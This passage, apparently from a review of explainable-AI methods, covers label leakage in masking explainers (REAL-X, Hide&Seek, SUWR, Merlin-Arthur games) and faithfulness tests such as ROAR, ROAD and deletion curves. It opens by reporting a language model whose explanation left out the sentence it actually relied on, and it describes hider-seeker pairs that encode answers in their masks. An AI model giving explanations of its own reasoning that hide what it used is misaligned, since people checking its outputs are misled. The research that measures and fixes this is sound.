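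Researchers asked the model to judge each review's opinion of the film and select the important words, and told it to include every word on which it had based the selection. In a review that called the day "resplendent" and the film "hollow", the model selected only "hollow". When the second sentence was changed so that the film was "resplendent" and the day "hollow", it selected only "resplendent". The model had clearly used the second sentence to choose between the adjectives, but it left that sentence out of the explanation. The same happened in more than 70% of the reviews. The STRIPE-X score, calculated on the five most common selections, was −2.78, far below the threshold of −0.69.

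This is strong evidence of leakage in these explanations, but it comes from one model and one artificial kind of review. The model may also have understood "important" as people often do. Many people asked to underline the words that show an opinion would underline "hollow" and leave the instruction to swap unmarked, even though they had followed it.

### Explaining the predicted class

Most attribution methods explain the score of one class at a time, which can also leak the answer. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, point out that LIME, SHAP and similar methods rank evidence for the chosen class at the top and evidence against it at the bottom. Showing only the highest-ranked parts can therefore make the class look more likely than it is.

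The problem is worst when the program explains the *true* label, as researchers sometimes have it do when they test a method. Suppose a label is 1 with probability (*x*₁ + 0.5)/2, where *x*₁ ranges from 0 to 1. If *x*₁ is 0.2, the probability is 0.35. If the label still turns out to be 1, the explanation hides *x*₁, because it is evidence against that label, and the probability appears to be 0.5. When *x*₁ supports the true label, the explanation shows it. Across many cases, the visible parts then predict the label better than the whole input does, which is impossible without information from the label itself.

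Using the class that the model *predicts* avoids this, because the prediction depends only on the input. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath prove that such explanations can't beat the whole input on average. They can still make individual predictions look too certain. In their example, *x*₁ is 1 with probability 0.8 and *x*₂ is a fair coin. The predicted class has a probability of 1 if *x*₁ is 1 and *x*₂ is 0, and 0.5 otherwise. The explanation shows *x*₁ when it is 1 and *x*₂ when *x*₁ is 0:

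| *x*₁, *x*₂ | Visible | Probability from the visible value | Probability from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | *x*₁ | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0 | *x*₁ | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | *x*₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0 | *x*₂ | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The last row also fits the coin definition. A reader who knew the rule could infer that *x*₁ is 0, because the explanation would have shown it if it were 1, and would correct 0.9 to 0.5. In the first row, by contrast, the choice to show *x*₁ adds no information beyond its value, because the explanation shows *x*₁ whenever it is 1, and 0.75 is the best estimate without *x*₂.

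Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath give the example of a hospital model that predicts a patient has a 52% risk of death, and a program that highlights the passages in the notes that support this prediction. A doctor who reads only those passages may miss the evidence against it, which could affect the patient's care.

They tested seven such methods on heart recordings, photographs of the retina and hospital discharge summaries, using a classifier trained in the same way as EVAL-X's. When the methods explained the true label, many of them selected a fraction of the input that predicted the label better than the whole input did. To judge how much of this could be estimation error, the researchers looked at methods that explain the full list of class probabilities, which can't leak the label on average. The parts selected by those methods also sometimes did better than the whole input, but by less,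 so leakage probably accounts for most of the excess.

The evidence is weaker for the predicted class. Methods that explain all the class probabilities had higher average scores on the heart recordings and retinal photographs, but lower averages on the discharge summaries. The best scores were often close. On the heart recordings, for example, the top method that explains all the class probabilities scored −0.068, and Grad-CAM, which explains one class, scored −0.069.

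Explaining one class is still reasonable if the user chooses the same class for every input. A chemist may want to know which parts of a molecule make it more likely to stop a bacterium from growing, whatever the model predicts for that molecule. The evidence for other diagnoses also matters to a doctor deciding how far to trust one, but Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath doubt that many users would have time to read a separate explanation for each.

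## Training the pair without the leak

The proof that the pair benefits from leakage relies on three conditions: the hider sees the whole input, the seeker learns from the hider's masks, and a fixed value marks each hidden part. Researchers have tried removing each condition in turn, and also keeping all three while adding an opponent that exploits any code the pair develops.

### A seeker that never trains on the hider's masks

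Jethani and colleagues proposed a remedy called REAL-X. Its seeker learns from randomly masked inputs, as the EVAL-X classifier does. The hider learns to make masks that keep this seeker's loss low, with a penalty for each visible part. The two can train in the same loop, or the seeker can train first, with similar results. Either way, the seeker never learns from the hider's masks. The seeker treats a blank temperature only as a missing value, so the hider can't use it to signal a warm day.

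A separately trained classifier identified 86.7% of handwritten digits correctly with REAL-X's masks and 11.4% with L2X's. The masks may differ in size, because REAL-X determines how many pixels to show. Radiologists who ranked explanations of chest X-rays also favoured REAL-X.

One drawback is that the seeker must handle every combination of visible parts, including many that rarely appear in training. Nearly all random masks for a 784-pixel digit leave between 350 and 434 pixels visible, while a useful explanation might show 20. Ellinson and colleagues suspect this mismatch is why REAL-X predicts less accurately than their own method.

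REAL-X also doesn't stop every leak. Suppose again that the label is the sum of two coins, each 0 or 1. A seeker trained on random masks guesses 1 when it sees nothing, 1.5 when it sees a single 1, and 0.5 when it sees a single 0. If the loss is the squared error plus a penalty of 0.5 per visible coin, the best hider does this:

| Coins | Sum | What the hider shows | Seeker's guess |
|---|---|---|---|
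| 1, 1 | 2 | One coin, a 1 | 1.5 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | Nothing | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | Nothing | 1 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | One coin, a 0 | 0.5 |

The average squared error is 0.125, with half a coin visible on average. A rule that doesn't leak can't get below 0.375 with so little visible. The hider has access to both coins and picks the view that leads the seeker closest to the right answer, so the error is low even though the seeker isn't decoding anything.

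Oosterhuis and colleagues found the same kind of excess in an experiment with ten yes-or-no features. They knew the exact probabilities, so they could use linear programming, an optimisation technique, to estimate the lowest error that any leak-free rule could reach for a given number of visible features. REAL-X, L2X and INVASE all had errors below this limit. Ellinson and colleagues nevertheless list REAL-X as avoiding leakage. They are right if leakage means a code that the seeker learns to read, but not under the broader definition, which covers any choice that depends on hidden values.

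### Random draws instead of blanks

Ellinson and colleagues keep joint training, which is faster and lets the seeker specialise in the masks it will actually receive. They remove the fixed value instead. Their method, Hide&Seek (2026), gives each feature a mask value *m* between 0 and 1 and blends the feature with a random replacement:

*z* = *m* · *x* + (1 − *m*) · *r*

Here *r* is a value of the same feature from a randomly chosen training example. If the temperature is 28 degrees and *r* is 12, the seeker receives 26.4 when the mask value is 0.9 and 13.6 when it is 0.1. A hidden temperature still looks like a temperature, so the seeker can't learn that one special number means "warm".

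Blending also solves the problem of the missing slope, because a small change in *m* produces a small change in *z*. Gradient descent can therefore train both networks directly, without a threshold, a Gumbel-softmax or trial and error. After training, a feature counts as important if its mask value is above 0.5.

The loss is the cross-entropy plus *λ* times the average mask value, and *λ* grows quadratically during training:

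*λ* = (*t*/*T*)² · *λ*_max

where *t* is the current round and *T* the total number of rounds. On the artificial data, *T* was 500 and *λ*_max was 0.3, so the penalty was 0.003 after 50 rounds, 0.075 halfway through and 0.3 at the end. As in the 2020 design of Tagaris and Stafylopatis, the seeker learns to classify before the hider removes much.

The shape of this curve strongly affects the results. With the quadratic rise, the masks found 98% of the important features on average, compared with 78% when the penalty rose in a straight line to the same maximum. With steeper curves, the masks found slightly more, up to 99%, but also marked more irrelevant features.

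### Six tasks with known answers

To test the masks, Ellinson and colleagues used six artificial tasks from earlier studies. Each example has 11 independent features, and a formula sets the probability of its label. In the first three tasks, the formula uses the same two or four features for every example. In the last three, the label follows one of the first three formulas if feature 11 is negative and another if it is not.

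The *true-positive rate* is the share of the important features that the mask marks. The *false-discovery rate* is the share of the marked features that are irrelevant. The table gives both, in that order, as medians of 20 runs in per cent:

| Task | Hide&Seek (2026) | INVASE | REAL-X | L2X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 9 | 30 / 70 |
| 2 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 4 | 75 / 25 |
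| 3 | 99 / 0 | 91 / 0 | 82 / 1 | 43 / 57 |
| 4, with switch | 99 / 4 | 90 / 4 | 98 / 15 | 44 / 65 |
| 5, with switch | 97 / 3 | 83 / 1 | 88 / 9 | 53 / 57 |
| 6, with switch | 98 / 4 | 90 / 9 | 91 / 4 | 53 / 47 |

These results understate how well L2X can perform. It must mark a fixed number of features, which inflates its false discoveries in tasks 4 and 5, and it did much better with a million training examples than with the 10,000 used here. REAL-X's results depend heavily on its settings. Oosterhuis and colleagues also ran it on task 4 and got a false-discovery rate of 42% instead of 15%.

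The clearest evidence about leakage is how often each method marked the switch. The median rate was 100% for Hide&Seek and REAL-X, about 51% for INVASE and about 58% for L2X. The last two are close to the 50% expected from a pair that hides the switch on one side of zero.

INVASE's true-positive rates in tasks 4 and 5 exactly match those of such a code. In task 5, three features matter when the switch is negative and five when it is positive. A mask that omits only the switch, and only when it is negative, includes two of the three features half the time and all five otherwise, which averages 83%. In task 4, omitting the switch only when it is positive gives 90%. When Ellinson and colleagues added the switch to INVASE's masks by hand, its true-positive rate rose to at least 99.8% in all three tasks, so leakage explains nearly all of its misses in those tasks.

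They then varied the correlation between features from 0 to 0.9. Hide&Seek still marked the switch in at least 99.4% of cases. INVASE's rate varied widely and fell to 5.9% at a correlation of 0.1. The rate can fall this far below 50% because a pair can leave the switch out altogether when the other visible features reveal which formula applies, as the drinks did in the café.

For training and explaining 10,000 examples each, the run times were:

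| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| L2X | 3 seconds |
| Hide&Seek (2026) | 5 seconds |
| REAL-X | 76 seconds |
| INVASE | 79 minutes |

Not all of this difference comes from the training method. INVASE had about 100,000 adjustable numbers and trained for 10,000 rounds, while Hide&Seek had about 3,000 and trained for 500.

### Where the new method does worse

The credit data are harder. Ellinson and colleagues took real records of 30,000 credit card holders, generated labels with the same six formulas, and used age as the switch. They report the *F1 score*, where 100 is perfect. It combines the share of important features found with the share of marked features that are important.

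| Task | Hide&Seek (2026) | INVASE | REAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 100 | 86 |
| 2 | 67 | 100 | 59 |
| 3 | 100 | 99 | 69 |
| 4, with switch | 74 | 57 | 62 |
| 5, with switch | 81 | 74 | 66 |
| 6, with switch | 71 | 62 | 52 |

Hide&Seek leads in the tasks with a switch, but INVASE is far better in task 2. The four important features in that task appear to be bills from consecutive months, which largely repeat each other. Hide&Seek draws each replacement separately, so the seeker may receive a run of bills that no customer would have, and this could be why it fails. Correlation alone can't explain the failure, because INVASE found all four bills.

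Extra features also cause problems for Hide&Seek. With 89 columns of pure noise added to the artificial data, its F1 score was between 66 and 77 in the tasks with a switch, and INVASE beat it in task 6 by 84 to 70. Averaging ten Hide&Seek models, each trained on a random 90% of the features, raised its scores, but INVASE still scored higher in task 6.

### The gap between the argument and the method

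Ellinson and colleagues argue that leakage is impossible if the mask contains only zeros and ones and the replacements are conditional draws, which fit the visible values. The completed input would then have the same distribution as real inputs, and the seeker could not tell which values were replacements.

The method they tested meets neither condition. It draws each replacement independently, so a seeker that had learned how features normally go together could spot replacements that don't fit. Ellinson and colleagues reply that these relationships are much harder to learn than the meaning of a single blank value, and their results with correlated features support this. The graded masks are a separate weakness. A feature with a mask value of 0.4 counts as unimportant, but if the real value and the replacement are independent and have the same variance, the blended value still has a correlation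 of 0.55 with the real one.

The argument itself is also flawed, because it treats the choice of visible features as fixed, when the hider bases that choice on the input. Suppose the input is a single fair coin toss whose value is the label, and the hider shows it when it is 1 and replaces it with a fresh toss when it is 0. The mask is yes-or-no, and the fresh toss is a proper conditional draw. The seeker receives a 1 in 75% of cases instead of 50%, and if it receives a 0, the label must be 0. Its average loss is 0.48, compared with 0.56 for a pair that shows the coin equally often but at random. The pair therefore still gains from leaking, although much less than it would with a blank, which would reduce its loss to zero.

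Ellinson and colleagues recognise this dependence in an appendix, where they try *knockoffs*, artificial replacements that preserve the correlations between features. They write that the guarantee for knockoffs holds only when the choice of features doesn't depend on the data. The same objection applies to their own argument, so the support for Hide&Seek comes from its experiments rather than from a proof. Knockoffs also didn't improve the results, and in task 6 they reduced the true-positive rate from 98% to 89%.

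### Choosing without seeing what stays hidden

Oosterhuis and colleagues do have a proof. To make sure that the choice of visible parts depends only on their own values, their method, called *sequential unmasking without reversion* (SUWR), starts with everything hidden:

1. The hider looks only at the parts visible so far and gives a probability of stopping. A random draw with that probability decides whether to stop.
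2. If the process continues, the hider chooses one or more further parts, again using only what is already visible.
3. The program reveals those parts. It can't hide them again later.
4. The steps repeat until the process stops or reaches a set limit, and the seeker classifies what is visible.

A hidden value can't affect the mask, because the hider never receives it. In the café, the hider would have to look up the temperature before choosing which drinks to check, and the temperature would then remain part of the explanation. In the three artificial tasks with a switch, SUWR learned to reveal the switch first, and it marked the switch every time.

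The drawback is that the hider must make its first choice without any information about the input. The choice can be random, but the odds have to be the same for every input. Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that if the mask may show only one feature, and every combination of values is possible, the choice can't depend on the input. A leak-free hider therefore can't go straight to the goldfinch's head. It has to uncover some other patch first, perhaps at the centre of the picture, and every patch it uncovers on the way stays in the explanation, even a patch of sky. In one of their examples, SUWR recognised a handbag from four patches, one of which was empty.

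SUWR also runs the hider once per step, which is slow if it reveals one pixel at a time. For pictures of clothing, Oosterhuis and colleagues revealed patches of nine pixels instead. SUWR was more accurate with six patches than a method that always shows the same ten. On handwritten digits, SUWR's choice of pixels for each image had almost no advantage over a fixed set once more than 30 pixels were visible.

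On task 4, SUWR found 98% of the important features, but 20% of the features it marked were irrelevant. Hide&Seek found 99% of the important features, and 4% of those it marked were irrelevant. The Hide&Seek figures come from a different study, and Ellinson and colleagues did not include SUWR in their comparison.

### A second hider that tries to mislead

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) lets the hider see everything and trains it with the seeker, but adds a hostile hider. The helpful hider is called Merlin, the hostile one Morgana and the seeker Arthur, after a type of proof system in computer science. Arthur doesn't know which hider made the mask, and he may answer "Don't know".

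Suppose the classes are "boat" and "island", and every picture contains both sea and sky. Merlin and Arthur could agree on a code in which Merlin shows sea for boats and sky for islands. Morgana can exploit this by showing the sky in a picture of a boat, so that Arthur answers "island". To avoid such errors, Arthur learns to answer "Don't know" to both sea and sky. Merlin can then no longer use the code and has to show the boat.

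Two measurable quantities describe how well this works:

- *Completeness* is the probability that Arthur gives the correct class when Merlin makes the mask. Let *ε_c* be the error rate in the worse of the two classes.
- *Soundness* is the probability that Arthur avoids the wrong class when Morgana makes the mask, either by giving the correct class or by answering "Don't know". Let *ε_s* be the rate at which Morgana succeeds, again in the worse class.

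Neither is enough alone. An Arthur who always answers "Don't know" has perfect soundness and a completeness of zero.

The guarantee concerns the *precision* of Merlin's masks, which is the probability that another input containing the same visible part belongs to the same class. For two classes, Wäldchen and colleagues prove that

precision ≥ 1 − *ε_c* − (*κ*/*α*) · *ε_s* / [1 − *ε_c* + *κ* · *ε_s* / (*α* · *B*)]

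*B* is the size of the larger class divided by the size of the smaller. The *relative success rate*, *α*, compares how often Morgana succeeds with how often Merlin does, on inputs that contain a part Merlin could use. The *asymmetric feature correlation*, *κ*, measures how strongly a group of features is concentrated in a few inputs of one class while spread over many inputs of the other.

An example with fish and fruit shows why the formula needs *κ*. The first class has six pictures with one fish each and one picture with six pieces of fruit. The second has six pictures with one piece of fruit each and one picture with all six fish. Each individual fish or fruit appears once in each class, so seeing it doesn't help identify the class, and the precision is 0.5. But Merlin can still show a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second. This strategy fails only for the two pictures with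 six objects, which are also the only ones where Morgana can mislead Arthur, so both error rates are 1/7. With *κ* = 1, the formula would give a lower bound of 0.71, which is higher than the actual precision. The correct value is *κ* = 6, which gives a lower bound of 0.36.

With *ε_c* = 0.05, *ε_s* = 0.01 and the other quantities equal to 1, the guaranteed precision is 0.94. It falls to 0.89 if *κ* is 6 and to 0.44 if *κ* is 100, which is useless for two equally common classes. Nobody can currently check whether *κ* is small for a real data set. *κ* can't exceed the number of features in one input, but that limit is enormous if any set of pixels counts as a feature. Wäldchen and colleagues assume that *κ* is moderate, and conjecture that if a group of features made *κ* large, Merlin would find it computationally hard to exploit them.

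The value of *α* depends on Morgana's skill. A weak Morgana rarely succeeds, which makes Arthur look sound when he isn't. An auditor checking a company's classifier therefore needs a Morgana at least as capable as the company's Merlin. For small tables, Morgana can try every selection of features, since there are only 3,432 ways to choose seven from 14.

In one experiment, Wäldchen and colleagues trained the system on census records to accept only men. Merlin could show one entry per person and was penalised for showing the entry for sex. When they trained without Morgana, Merlin showed "education" for men and "hours per week" for women, and Arthur still discriminated by sex. When they trained with Morgana, Merlin showed the entry for sex again despite the penalty. Merlin stopped showing it when they raised the penalty, but accuracy dropped to 45%, about the level of guessing.

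This convincingly shows that the opponent can break a code. But the opponent doesn't stop Merlin from using real proxies. Wäldchen and colleagues had removed marital status and relationship from the records because both are strongly correlated with sex. If those entries had been included, Merlin could have used them to tell Arthur a person's sex.

They also compared the guarantee with measured precision on pairs of handwritten digits, 2 against 4 and 6 against 9. The guaranteed value was always below the measured one, as it should be if the assumption holds. It was close to the measured value for large masks but far below it for very small ones.

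### From pixels to concepts

The game works poorly on larger pictures, where Merlin and Morgana have too many pixels to choose from. Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Concept Verifier*, therefore play it with concepts. For photographs, a frozen vision-language model first measures how well the picture matches each phrase in a fixed vocabulary. Merlin and Morgana each choose 32 of these phrases, and Arthur sees only the scores for the chosen ones. The table gives completeness on three collections, with the accuracy of an ordinary network for comparison:

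| Collection | Game with pixels | Game with concepts | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 15.3% | 83.3% | 81.5% |
| ImageNet | 35.1% | 67.0% | 76.0% |
| COCOLogic | 42.6% | 75.4% | 65.8% |

Soundness was at least 97.9% with concepts, a large gain over pixels. But some of that gain must come from the vision-language model, which had already learned from a huge collection of captioned pictures.

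However, the guarantee becomes harder to use. Measuring precision requires other inputs with the same values for the chosen concepts, and scores on a continuous scale almost never repeat. Turan and colleagues say that *κ* and *α* can't in general be estimated from data either, so they treat the theory as motivation and report only completeness and soundness. Hiding a concept is also weaker than hiding a region, because the model computes every score from the whole picture. The score for "mug" may also reflect the table and the spoon.

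Training three networks against each other takes more computation than training one classifier and is less stable. It can also make the classifier rely less on shortcuts, but only if some training pictures lack them. Turan and colleagues tested this on computer-generated scenes in which, for example, the cubes in one class were always grey during training but not in the final test. When 5% of the training scenes were free of such shortcuts, accuracy on the three-class version fell by 0.7 points in the final test, compared with 2.3 points for a similar classifier trained without the game. When every training scene contained the shortcut, accuracy fell by 5.2 points with the game and 3.7 without it. Morgana can't show that a grey cube is misleading if it always indicates the right class during training.

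## Testing whether a mask is faithful

Turan and colleagues knew which shortcuts their scenes contained because they had planted them. With ordinary photographs, researchers don't know in advance what a classifier relies on. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that if we knew what mattered to a model, we wouldn't need to estimate it. Researchers therefore use indirect tests of *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation matches what the classifier depends on. Sarpong and Commey note that these tests are not equivalent.

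### Deletion and insertion curves

The most common test uses the map's ranking to decide what to hide:

1. Rank the parts of the input by attribution.
2. For the *deletion curve*, hide the highest-ranked part, then the next, until nothing is visible. Record the score after each step.
3. For the *insertion curve*, start with everything hidden and reveal the parts in the same order.
4. Average the scores along each curve, which gives the area under it. A good ranking has a low deletion area and a high insertion area.

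For the three-region goldfinch from the section on random masks, suppose one map ranks the regions head, wing, branch, and another ranks them in the opposite order:

| Step | Deletion, head first | Deletion, branch first | Insertion, head first | Insertion, branch first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.45 |

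Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, subtract the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single number. The head-first map gets 0.63 and the branch-first map −0.07.

The curves depend only on the order of the parts, so a map that gives the head 0.55 and the wing 0.20 gets the same curves as one that gives them 0.21 and 0.20. The test also relies on one order being right at every step. Suppose part C alone scores 0.3, while A and B score 0.8 together and 0 separately. C is then the best single part, but A and B are the best pair, so no ranking is best for both sizes. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) also warns against comparing the curves of different networks directly, because one network may give more confident probabilities than another.

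Researchers who work on text often measure the score after a single removal instead of plotting a whole curve. They remove the top-ranked words and call the fall in the score *comprehensiveness*, or keep only those words and call the change *sufficiency*. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues show in *Goodhart’s Law Applies to NLP’s Explanation Benchmarks* (2024) that such scores can rise even when the explanations don't improve.

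### A test that hides parts the way the method does

Deletion tests have the same weakness as the methods they evaluate. Because of the missingness bias that Sridhar and colleagues measured, a map made with black patches could mark irrelevant parts of a brain scan as important, and a deletion test that also used black patches would score the map as faithful.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, show that the choice of fill can change which input should rank first, even for a linear model. Take the score 2*x*₁ + *x*₂, with *x*₁ = 0.1 and *x*₂ = 0.9. Setting *x*₁ to zero changes the score by 0.2, and setting *x*₂ to zero changes it by 0.9, so *x*₂ should rank first. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the score by 1.0 on average for *x*₁ and by 0.5 for *x*₂, so *x*₁ should rank first.

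Picard and colleagues prove that the sliding square, RISE, integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input get the best possible deletion scores when parts of the input are hidden with zeros. When they are hidden with noise, the best scores go to the plain gradient, known as Saliency, and to SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. (As printed, the noise raises the model's score when a weight is positive, so the second result makes sense only if the test measures the size of the change rather than the size of the fall.) Neither group of methods is wrong about the model, because each describes the effect of a different way of hiding the input.

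The same thing happens with real networks. Picard and colleagues ranked more than 15 methods on ResNet-50 by deletion, and the ranking changed considerably with the fill. Insertion rankings were much steadier across 11 fills, but for a bad reason. Insertion starts from a picture that is all fill, and on average 80% of its score came from pictures unlike anything in the training data. A map scores well if the pixels it ranks highest quickly make the picture resemble the training data.

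A more realistic fill can mislead the test, because a generative model may restore what was hidden. If a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, the generative model replaces the snow with more snow, and a map that faithfully ranks the snow first fails the test. Picard and colleagues instead compute a fill image for each network that brings its second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible. This fill removed more information than the usual fills while staying closer to the training data, but each network gets a different fill and therefore a different test.

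### ROAR: remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues tried to separate the loss of information from the shock of a strange picture. Their test, ROAR, trains a new network for which the altered pictures are normal:

1. Make a map for every picture in the training and test sets.
2. In each picture, replace the top-ranked 10% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training pictures.
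4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures. A larger fall means a better map.
5. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.

Hooker and colleagues showed what retraining adds with an artificial example in which only four of 16 features carried information about the label. They deliberately ranked those four last, the worst possible order, and removed features from the top of the ranking. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it didn't fall until the 12 useless features were gone.

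On ImageNet, ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of whole pictures correctly. When a random 90% of the pixels were replaced, its accuracy dropped to 0.5%. A network retrained on such pictures reached 63.53%, so most of the drop occurred because the original network hadn't been trained on pictures like these.

Hooker and colleagues tested three popular explanation methods: plain gradients, integrated gradients, and guided backpropagation, a variant of plain gradients that discards negative values on the way back through the network. On all three photo collections, removing the pixels these methods ranked highest reduced accuracy less than removing random pixels. An edge-detecting filter that doesn't use the network did at least as well as these methods. SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squares of 15 noisy gradient maps, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of such maps, did far better than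 random.

The test takes a lot of computation, since it involves training five networks on each of 540 altered data sets, counting a companion test that kept the top pixels instead. The more serious objection is that the retrained network is a different model, which Hsia and colleagues write is "no longer the object of interest". For the horse classifier, a faithful map marks the copyright tag, but a network retrained without tags can learn to recognize horses by their legs, so its accuracy hardly falls. A false map that marks the legs gets the same result, because a network retrained without the legs can still use the tag.

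Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the models differ, but argue that a fall in accuracy very probably means the removed pixels were informative to the original model too. If accuracy holds up, either the pixels were useless or other pixels carried the same information. Testing several levels of removal should reveal the second case, because accuracy should fall once the last copy of the information is removed. This is a reasonable way to find pixels that carry information about the class, but the horse example shows that it can't determine which of two informative parts the original network used.

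### ROAD: a fill that is harder to spot

Retraining also brings back leakage, this time in the test. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, the program covers it in grey, and the new network gets the answer from the position of the grey patch. Accuracy stays high, so the good map scores badly.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured how much the positions of the hidden pixels reveal about an image's class. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, without any colours. With masks from one explanation method, the network identified the class almost 80% of the time, compared with 85% for a network given the full pictures.

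The ROAD test fills in hidden pixels so that they are hard to detect. Each hidden pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four that share a side and 1/12 for each of the four at the corners. If the side neighbours are all 0.6 and the corner neighbours are all 0.3, the pixel becomes 0.5. When some neighbours are hidden too, ROAD solves the equations for all the hidden pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't recognise filled pixels by their exact averages.

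Rong and colleagues judged the fill for removed pixels by whether two versions of the test agreed, one removing the most important pixels first and the other the least important. When the fill was a fixed colour, the two versions gave unrelated rankings of eight gradient-based methods. Among the four methods whose curves they plot together, one was worst when the most important pixels were removed first and best when the least important were.

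| Rankings compared | Rank correlation, fixed colour | Rank correlation, averaged neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first and least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| The same, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

ROAD omits retraining because it no longer changed the ranking of methods much. This cut the time to test one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds, and the test now runs on the network being explained. But the tests with and without retraining could agree because they share a bias.

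### Blurred maps and the attempt to remove gradually

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a bias toward blurred maps in both ROAR and ROAD. They blurred the finished maps without using the picture or the network again. Blurring can't add information about the network, so it shouldn't improve the result of a sound test. Yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81.

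The cause is the shape of what the test removes. Song and colleagues replaced a random half of the pixels in each photograph from a bird collection, and a retrained network was still right 71% of the time. When they instead replaced a randomly placed rectangle of the same size, accuracy was only 28%. The remaining neighbours of scattered pixels carry nearly the same information as the pixels removed, while a rectangle can cover the whole bird. ROAD's fill uses those neighbours to restore the scattered pixels.

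This weakens some of the earlier results. Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two winning methods removed whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread over the picture, so part of the winners' lead may reflect the shape of the removed regions. This also matters for masking methods, many of which are designed to produce smooth blobs. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a ROAR test on CIFAR-10 in which Grad-CAM and the smooth masks of Fong and colleagues did best. With integrated gradients, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels were gone. The researchers' own method did slightly worse than the top two, but matched them once its maps were smoothed.

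Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, object that removing a pixel is all or nothing. Suppose two classes differ by 1 in the first pixel and by 2 in the second. One map gives these pixels 1 and 2, the other 2 and 1. The first is better, but either pixel alone is enough to tell the classes apart, so accuracy falls only after both are gone and ROAR rates the maps equally. GOAR instead treats the map as a direction:

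1. Subtract the map from the picture, value by value, so that every pixel moves a little.
2. Add some noise and let a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into realistic pictures, clean up the result.
3. Retrain on the cleaned pictures.
4. Count every picture that the new network has misclassified at any strength of subtraction so far.

The second step matters because the new network could otherwise recognise the class from traces of the subtracted map. Park and colleagues report that GOAR agrees well with the known answers on artificial data and on simple models whose important features can be read directly. But GOAR still tests a retrained network, and it suits gradients, which indicate whether to raise or lower each pixel's value, better than masks. A mask only marks which pixels to show, so subtracting it would just darken them.

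### Tests with a known answer

Artificial data avoid much of this, as in the six tasks on which Ellinson and colleagues tested their hider. However, a network can reach high accuracy by learning an unintended rule instead of the one that generated the data. A faithful map would then differ from the expected map, which is based on the generating rule.

Training two networks to name different objects in the same pictures can help test whether a map is faithful. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) uses pictures that contain two objects, such as a digit and a shape. One network learns to name the digit, and the other learns to name the shape. Both then receive the same picture, so any difference between their maps must come from the networks. The maps highlighted the object that determined each network's label. If one object never helps to predict the label, a well-trained network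 has little reason to use it, so we can be more confident about which features the network uses than when the labels follow a rule with many correlated features.

*FunnyBirds* (2023) offers a more detailed test, using 50,000 training pictures and 500 test pictures of computer-generated birds from 50 invented species. Every complete bird has a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail, and the exact pixels of each part are known. An experimenter can draw the same bird without its beak, measure how far the score falls, and compare the fall with the importance the map gives the beak. The new picture shows what was behind the beak, so no grey square is needed. Removing a part doesn't turn the bird into another species, because all complete birds have all five parts.

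The known answer still comes from removing parts, so two parts that can replace each other look useless when removed one at a time, as the two goldfinches did. The pictures are also far simpler than photographs, so success with five clean parts doesn't guarantee success with the copyright tag, whose place and shape nobody would have marked in advance.

### Scrambling the network

A weaker test doesn't require knowing the correct map. If a map describes a trained network, replacing the network's weights with random numbers should change the map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) illustrates this with the score *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, whose gradient, (*w*₁, *w*₂), changes when the weights do. In a deep network, the experimenter randomises the layers all at once, one after another until all are random, or one at a time while the others keep their trained weights, and measures how similar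 the old and new maps are. A second check is to train the network on shuffled labels, from which it can't learn anything general about the classes.

According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods in the 2018 study fully passed both checks. For a handwritten 0, most methods produced nearly the same map for a network trained on shuffled labels as for a properly trained one. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation among the methods that failed. Such methods can outline the object convincingly because its outline is already in the image.

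The result depends on the images, though. Guided backpropagation passed in the two-object experiment. When an image shows only a digit on a black background, a map has little else to mark, so similar maps may be due more to the digit than to the method. The result also depends on the similarity measure, because some measures in the 2018 study distinguished maps that looked the same.

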